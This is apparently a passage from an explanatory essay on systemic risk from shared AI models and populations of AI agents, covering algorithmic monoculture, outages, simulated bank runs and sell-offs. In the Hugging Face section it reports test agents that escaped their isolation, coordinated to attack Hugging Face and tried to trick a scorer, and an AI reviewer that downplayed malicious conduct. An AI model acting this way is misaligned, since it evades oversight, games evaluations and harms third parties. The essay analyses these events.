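Research on algorithmic monoculture, where one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain kind, suggests that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group may make worse decisions overall when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before.

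Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm chooses first. An algorithm ranks the good candidate first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent. For a human recruiter, the figures are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and each firm's recruiter makes independent mistakes. If both firms use recruiters, one of them hires the good candidate 88 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 85 per cent, because when the first firm chooses badly, the second relies on the same mistaken ranking.

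Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires the good candidate 42.5 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 40.5 per cent with a recruiter. If its rival uses a recruiter, the figures are 50.5 and 44 per cent. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and end up worse off than if both had used recruiters.

The loss in this example is small. The best result, 91 per cent, comes when one firm uses a recruiter and the other uses the algorithm. That is 1.07 times the result when both choose selfishly, a ratio economists call the price of anarchy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight limit on such losses in a model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

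Another risk is that every firm rejects the same people. In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If one model ranks the applicants for all firms, 75 per cent get no interview. If 20 firms each pick a language model at random, about 20 per cent get none, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings were random. Some of this agreement may be justified, because firms with perfect judgement would also choose the same quarter. The exclusion rate alone therefore does not show how many applicants are rejected because of a shared mistake.

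Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion. They also warn against condemning it by quick analogy with agriculture, where the word comes from. Their arguments concern the quality and fairness of ordinary decisions, so they do not weaken the worst-case result, which follows from the shared shock alone.

### When a provider stops working

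The clearest common-cause failures so far are outages. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the service that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models failed for about four hours. OpenAI traced the problem to new monitoring software that overloaded the systems controlling its servers. In October 2025, a fault in an address directory at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted its cloud services for much of a day, along with apps such as Snapchat and Signal. A month later, an oversized configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, interrupted services including ChatGPT and the social network X. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

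Most of the affected services had no dealings with one another, so almost all the loss occurred in the first step. An outage is also a comparatively mild failure for an AI agent, because it is obvious within minutes and a stopped agent cannot send money or delete files. A model that keeps running with a new flaw may do harm until someone notices.

Customers can still amplify an outage by switching to another provider at the same time. Suppose provider A handles 60 per cent of all requests and provider B handles the other 40, with spare capacity for 10 more. If A fails and every customer switches automatically, B receives twice the load it can carry. If B collapses, the loss grows from 60 to 100 per cent of requests, a ratio of 1.67. If B turns away what it cannot handle and its own customers keep their service, the loss falls to 50 per cent.

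### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on a set of computer-security tasks with reduced safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from each other, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the incident with the evaluation organisation METR. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the findings, reports that the most common motive the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

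Much of the evidence points to a common cause. One unreleased research model accounted for nearly all the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent. The agents also faced similar circumstances. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were ones no model had solved, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Cheating had also succeeded in earlier training runs, which reinforced it. Many agents would probably have looked for a way to cheat even if they had never exchanged a message.

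Other evidence points to communication between agents. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that another agent issued about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. A shared model alone does not explain why so many agents attacked the same company by the same route in the same few days.

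A shared model also does not make every agent act alike. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* quotes the reasoning of one agent that identified the activity as malicious and did not take part.

Both causes probably mattered, and their effects may have multiplied. Agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks were likely to find the same messages useful, which would raise the chance that each message recruited another attacker. The amplification ratio would separate the two effects, but the total of 700 attackers isn't enough to calculate it. We would also need to know how many agents would have attacked without the message board. Communication doubled the attack if 350 would have done so anyway, and multiplied it a hundredfold if only seven would have.

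Nagaraj and Lee explain why such totals cannot identify the cause. A hidden common factor, contagion and imitation can all make agents fail together, and they look the same in aggregate data. Separating them requires varying which agents can contact each other. Here, that would mean running the same model on the same tasks with and without a message board, then repeating the test with a different model. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. The share of activity due to GPT-5.6 Sol cannot replace this test because it does not show what fraction of that model's agents took part.

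The investigators also had a common-cause problem, because they relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, and a second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no specific evidence that either reviewer acted this way on purpose.

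## Do populations of AI agents produce runs, sell-offs and failures that cannot be undone?

The bounds on amplification weaken or disappear when creditors withdraw their money, when holders of the same asset sell it, or when a failure itself destroys value. The loss then depends on how members of the network react or on how much value a failure destroys, and AI agents may differ from banks on both. Researchers have recently measured how agents built on language models behave in runs and sell-offs, but the case that failures among agents destroy a lot of value still rests mostly on theory.

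### Language models as depositors

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, used 15 agents as depositors at one bank. Their simulation program, FRAIL, keeps the accounts, and the agents only decide what to do with their money. The bank holds 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets against deposits of 15. At the end, each unit of assets pays 1.131 and each unit of deposits earns 1.114, so the bank can pay everyone and keep about 1.5. Assets sold early fetch only 0.85 per unit. In each of 12 rounds, an agent can withdraw its whole deposit at face value or leave it in.

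No borrower of this bank defaults, so only withdrawals can make it fail. Once the cash is gone, each withdrawal of 1 forces the bank to sell assets that would have paid 1.33 at the end, while cancelling a debt of only 1.11. The bank loses 0.22 each time and becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass 8.48 of the 15. A depositor who has not withdrawn by then recovers about 0.84. Withdrawing pays 1 and staying pays 1.114 if the bank survives, so a depositor who had to make a single, final choice should stay only if it put the bank's chance of survival above roughly 59 per cent.

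A second setting is about renewing loans. Eight creditors have each lent 1 to a borrower at 2 per cent interest per round, and two of the loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan by a round. The borrower has 0.2 in cash and assets of 9.5 that mature from round 4 onwards, or fetch 70 per cent of their value if sold early. If both creditors in the first pair demand repayment, the borrower is left with assets of 6.87, less than the 6.89 it will owe the other six, and it defaults at once.

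The third setting reverses the problem, because the agents must bring money in. Fifteen backers can each pledge 1 to a project that needs 14. Pledged money earns no interest until the project launches, so every backer prefers to pledge last. If the project never launches, the backers get their pledges back.

Fu and colleagues ran these games in September 2026 with seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran five trials per model in each setting, and all agents in a trial used the same model. In the baseline, the agents could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cause trouble. The bank failed in 27 of 35 trials (77 per cent) and the borrower in 29 of 35 (83 per cent). The project failed to launch in 8 of 35 trials, five of them with Claude Sonnet 5.

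With four of the seven models, the bank failed in all five trials. DeepSeek's agents never brought down the bank, but they brought down the borrower every time. Five trials is a small sample, so even for a model that always failed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 43 per cent.

A complete run on the bank destroys 4.2 of the 18.2 that everyone together could have had. This 4.2 is the difference between what the assets pay at the end and what they sell for in a quick sale. The baseline trials lost 3.3 on average, with no initial loss.

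### How much the 77 per cent tells us

The failure rate does not estimate how often agents would run on a real bank. Fu and colleagues chose parameters that make failure likely but avoidable, and their game has no deposit insurance or central bank. They also told each model to simulate a depositor and reminded it that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". An agent that manages a customer's savings might behave differently.

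The way the agents answer also makes runs easier. Each agent reports a probability of withdrawing, and the program then draws its action at random. Depositors that leave cannot return, so small probabilities add up. If every depositor reported 7 per cent in every round, an average of 58 per cent would have left after 12 rounds, which is enough to make the bank fail. A person who was 93 per cent inclined to stay would probably just stay. The agents' reported probabilities were much higher than 7 per cent and climbed towards 53 per cent in the baseline, so the design cannot explain the whole result. Fu and colleagues mention a version in which agents choose outright whether to stay or leave as a possible further check.

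The failures do not depend on one set of parameters. When Fu and colleagues repeated the trials with four of the models, giving the bank better returns and more cash, the bank survived only 3 of 20.

### Rules that keep the money in place

Fu and colleagues then let the agents make promises that the program enforces, under three rules. Under the first, the bank, borrower or founder pays agents that promise to stay. Under the second, it asks for the same promise without payment, and an agent can leave after one round's notice. Under the third, the depositors, creditors or backers form their own coalition, which takes longer to leave.

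| Share of trials that ended in failure | No rule | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Loan renewal | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Paying agents to stay worked least well for the bank and the borrower. Promised payments count as new debts, so the bank made few offers. It secured 8.9 of its 15 in deposits on average, compared with 10.2 under the unpaid agreement and 11.9 under the coalition. The coalition cut the average loss in the bank game from 3.3 to 1.1, but results differed sharply between models. With coalitions, the banks of five models survived all 25 trials, while those of the two GPT models failed in 9 of 10.

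In trials where agents committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds, 82 per cent succeeded, against 37 per cent where they committed a tenth or less. Fu and colleagues attribute this to confidence, because agents that see others commit early expect the system to hold. Some of the effect is arithmetic. Committed deposits cannot leave, so while 6.52 of the 15 deposited is locked in, withdrawals cannot pass 8.48 and the bank cannot fail. Coalitions held just short of that, 6.35 on average, after the first round alone. Depositors outside the coalition still reported a withdrawal probability near 20 per cent per round. If all 15 depositors had behaved that way, an unprotected bank would on average have failed within four rounds, so the lock probably contributed more to the success rate than confidence did.

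When AI agents control deposits or short-term loans, the analogy with a bank run is exact, because the agents hold the same claims and face the same incentives as human creditors. The analogy is only verbal when agents stop using a tool they distrust, unless their departure leaves the remaining agents worse off. For deposits, a supervisor could read the largest possible loss from the bank's balance sheet. Estimating the expected loss also requires knowing the share of deposits that agents control and how each agent's readiness to withdraw changes with the withdrawals it observes. FRAIL measures this response in an artificial game, but it would have to be measured separately for real accounts.

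### Agents that can leave faster

Human depositors can already run quickly. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023, according to Fu and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) shows how AI could make runs more likely even if agents have exactly the same goals as people.

In their model a large number of traders each decide whether to run or stay. Staying costs c and brings in b if no crisis follows. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who get out exceeds the system's resilience θ, which each trader knows only roughly. A trader on the borderline between running and staying has no idea how many others will run, and in equilibrium treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For that trader the chance of avoiding a crisis is therefore θ, and staying breaks even when bθ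 = c. The system collapses whenever its resilience is below

θ* = c/b

Now suppose that people who try to get out succeed only with probability p, because their orders arrive late, while AI agents always succeed. If AI agents make up a share μ of all traders, the largest share that can get out is (1 − μ)p + μ. The borderline trader spreads its guess over that range instead, and the threshold becomes

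θ* = (c/b) [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 if all the traders are people, 0.40 if half are AI agents and 0.50 if all are AI agents. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first market and collapse in the other two. AI agents can raise the threshold by at most a factor of 1/p, which is 1.67 here.

If every trader judges θ more precisely, the threshold stays the same, but everybody runs when θ is below it and nobody runs when θ is above it. If traders rely mainly on the same public information, the same θ can lead to several outcomes. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore recommend that central banks commit in advance to lending facilities that start automatically, since traders who know about them have less reason to expect a collapse.

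Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that crises which once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, as a precedent. Their model cannot support the claim, because it does not represent how long a crisis takes, and speed enters it only as a better chance of getting out. They present no data on AI agents, and FRAIL does not test their formula, because it includes no slower human depositors for comparison.

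### Traders that react to the same news

Selling an asset lowers its price for everyone who holds it, whereas a withdrawal drains one bank. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how three language models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) manage a shareholding. All three sold the entire holding after reading one fake headline. They did the same when shown real hoaxes, including the false press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

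Those decisions were measured, but the crashes that follow from them are simulated. Wang and Saxena built an artificial market and added agents that decide as the models did. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every trial, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In another experiment, with no false news, a shock like that of 2010 lowered the price by 9.2 per cent without the agents and by 17.3 per cent with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall.

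Only the second experiment contains the loop that drives a fire sale. A headline that reaches 400 agents at once is a common cause, like a fault in a shared model. If the loop in the second experiment were linear, each fall of 1 per cent would trigger sales that lower the price by a further 0.47 per cent, since 9.2/(1 − 0.47) is about 17.3. With about 850 such agents, each fall of 1 per cent would trigger a further fall of 1 per cent, and the price would stop falling only when the agents had nothing left to sell. This estimate is rough, because agents that sell everything in one order do not react in proportion to the price.

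The risk of a sell-off depends less on the number of agents than on how much they hold compared with what other investors are ready to buy. Wang and Saxena write that the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by agents by September 2026. They consider thinly traded shares the most exposed, because small orders can move the price.

US exchanges pause trading in a large company's stock after an extreme price move, but this pause never started in 300 simulated trials with a fake headline. Two controls outside the language model prevented both kinds of crash: a halt that freezes orders without waiting for the model to respond, and fixed limits on losses. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found no such halt in any of the papers. Seven of the designs have published code, none of which enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the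 model. Commercial systems may add controls that research code leaves out.

Agents can also trade alike without a dramatic headline. Wang and Saxena review several studies of such herding. In one, the share-price predictions of eight language models moved together. In another, traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike. In a third, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of forecasters in a group of n is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The third study's result implies a ρ of about 0.68, and at that correlation even a million forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

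Similar forecasts turn into a sell-off only if the agents hold the same assets and act on their forecasts at about the same time. The analogy with a fire sale is exact for agents that sell because prices fall, and the same product of holdings, sales and price impact determines the strength of the feedback loop. The analogy is only partial for agents that respond to news. A bound would require knowing, for each asset, how much the agents hold in total, how much they sell for every 1 per cent fall in price, and how far each sale moves the price in a stressed market. Brokers could record the first two, but price impact is as hard to estimate for agents as it is for banks.

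### Where "18 to 54 per cent" comes from

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, offer a figure for the market as a whole, namely that AI adoption makes losses in extreme events 18 to 54 per cent larger. They derive it from a model in which a share φ of investors uses AI. The forecasts of these investors share a common error, and ρ measures how similar the forecasts are. When the price departs from an asset's true value, the value itself moves towards the price by a fraction β, for example because a lower share price makes it harder for a company to borrow. Meng and Chen combine these quantities with the price impact of trading, λ′, into

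r = φρβ / λ′

and multiply extreme losses by 1/(1 − r), the sum of a geometric series like the earlier ones.

The paper estimates φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, so the numerator of r is about 0.118. It then puts r between 0.15 and 0.35, so 1/(1 − r) runs from 1.18 to 1.54, which gives the published range. Those values of r require a λ′ between about 0.34 and 0.78, but the main text gives no value for λ′. The increase would be 13 per cent at a λ′ of 1 and over 140 per cent at 0.2. Because φ, ρ and β are pure numbers while λ′ is a price change per unit traded, r also depends on the unit used to count trades.

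The direction of the effect is also doubtful. In a fire sale, losses grow faster when each sale moves the price further, but in this formula a smaller price impact makes the amplification larger. Meng and Chen define λ as the inverse of market depth, so a fall in λ should mean a deeper market, yet they interpret it as a thinner one.

The three estimates are indirect. The value of φ comes from US investment managers' quarterly filings, in which the average similarity of portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 in the years up to 2022. That period mostly predates trading by language models. The value of ρ comes from a comparison of returns, which differed 36 per cent less within pairs of institutions that use AI than within other pairs. Meng and Chen derive β from how long prices stay away from values based on analysts' forecasts, and call it their least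 directly identified parameter because ordinary learning by investors would produce the same pattern.

One result in the filings favours the model. The spread of returns among institutions that use AI was only 8 per cent wider in periods of market stress than in calm periods, while the spread among other institutions was 41 per cent wider. AI users may therefore make the same mistakes in good and bad times, although there were few crisis quarters to test this on. The result does not measure the size of losses. The range of 18 to 54 per cent comes from a disputable formula with rough inputs, and nobody has observed it in a real crash.

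### What a failed agent destroys

When an agent fails, people may have to trace what it did, replace passwords and restore files, while everything that relied on the agent waits.

Some of these costs act like a bankruptcy cost. The purchasing agent described earlier has a net worth of 10 and debts of 90, a third of them to other agents. Suppose a thief takes 11 from it, leaving it 1 short of what it owes, and the clean-up costs 15. If the agent pays for the clean-up from its own account, its creditors lose 16 instead of 1, and the other agents bear 5.3 of that. If its owner pays from other funds, the total loss is the same, but the creditors lose only 1.

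Glasserman and Young's extended bound assumes that the clean-up cost grows with the shortfall, at a rate γ. But replacing passwords costs about the same whether the thief took 11 or 40, so in this example γ would be 15 for the small theft and 0.5 for the large one. With a third of debts owed to other agents, the bound requires γ below 2, so it doesn't cover the small theft. Clean-up costs are thus more like the fixed cost per bankruptcy in other models, where the number of failures matters more than their size.

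The loss from halting an agent depends on who relies on it. If 20 others each lose 2 for every hour without it, a five-hour halt causes a total loss of 200, even if the original error caused a loss of only 1. An agent that trades shares can usually stop for an hour with little loss, but stopping one that approves a hospital's orders delays all the work that depends on them. The parallel with finance is only partial, because the loss reaches the dependent agents without passing through an unpaid debt, and no share of debts limits it. Wang and Saxena recommend halting as the remedy, so whoever designs the halt has to weigh the losses it causes against the damage it prevents. They cite a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked either a kill switch for their AI models or a protocol for reporting failures.

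Some harm cannot be undone, such as a leaked medical record or the deletion of an archive that had no copy. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention helps against such harm, and they extend this argument to agents that run continuously under supervision. In the simplest case, irreversible actions occur at a constant rate h, and the chance of at least one within a time T is 1 − exp(−hT). At one action per 1,000 days, the chance within a year is 31 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no policy of monitoring and intervention changes this probability, and that only lowering h does. If all agents are equally prone to the action, removing the relevant permission from half of them would halve h and reduce the chance within a year to 17 per cent.

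Like their earlier proof, this one fails if a reviewer can still cancel the action, for example because the system delays every deletion by 30 days. Designers can make many actions reversible this way, though the system becomes somewhat slower, whereas a bank cannot eliminate the costs of its own bankruptcy.

In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, irreversible actions matter more when there are attackers, because an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by switching to harm that detection cannot stop. Operators spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others whom their failure would have reached. Removing a dangerous permission protects against attackers however skilled they become, while detection has to improve as fast as they do. Nagaraj and Lee derive these results from models and do not test them on recorded attacks.

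Irreversible harm is at most partly analogous to a default cost. An agent that deletes an archive may owe nobody anything, so the loss occurs without a default. If a court or a contract sets a price on the archive, that price can be counted in the initial loss. Without a price, the resemblance is only verbal, and there is no ratio of losses to bound.

Bounding the costs that can be priced would require incident records that give the size of the original error, the cost of the clean-up, the losses of those who depended on the agent, and the share of the total that other agents bore. Records of small errors would be the most useful, because a fixed clean-up cost is largest relative to a small error, but companies have the least reason to report such errors.
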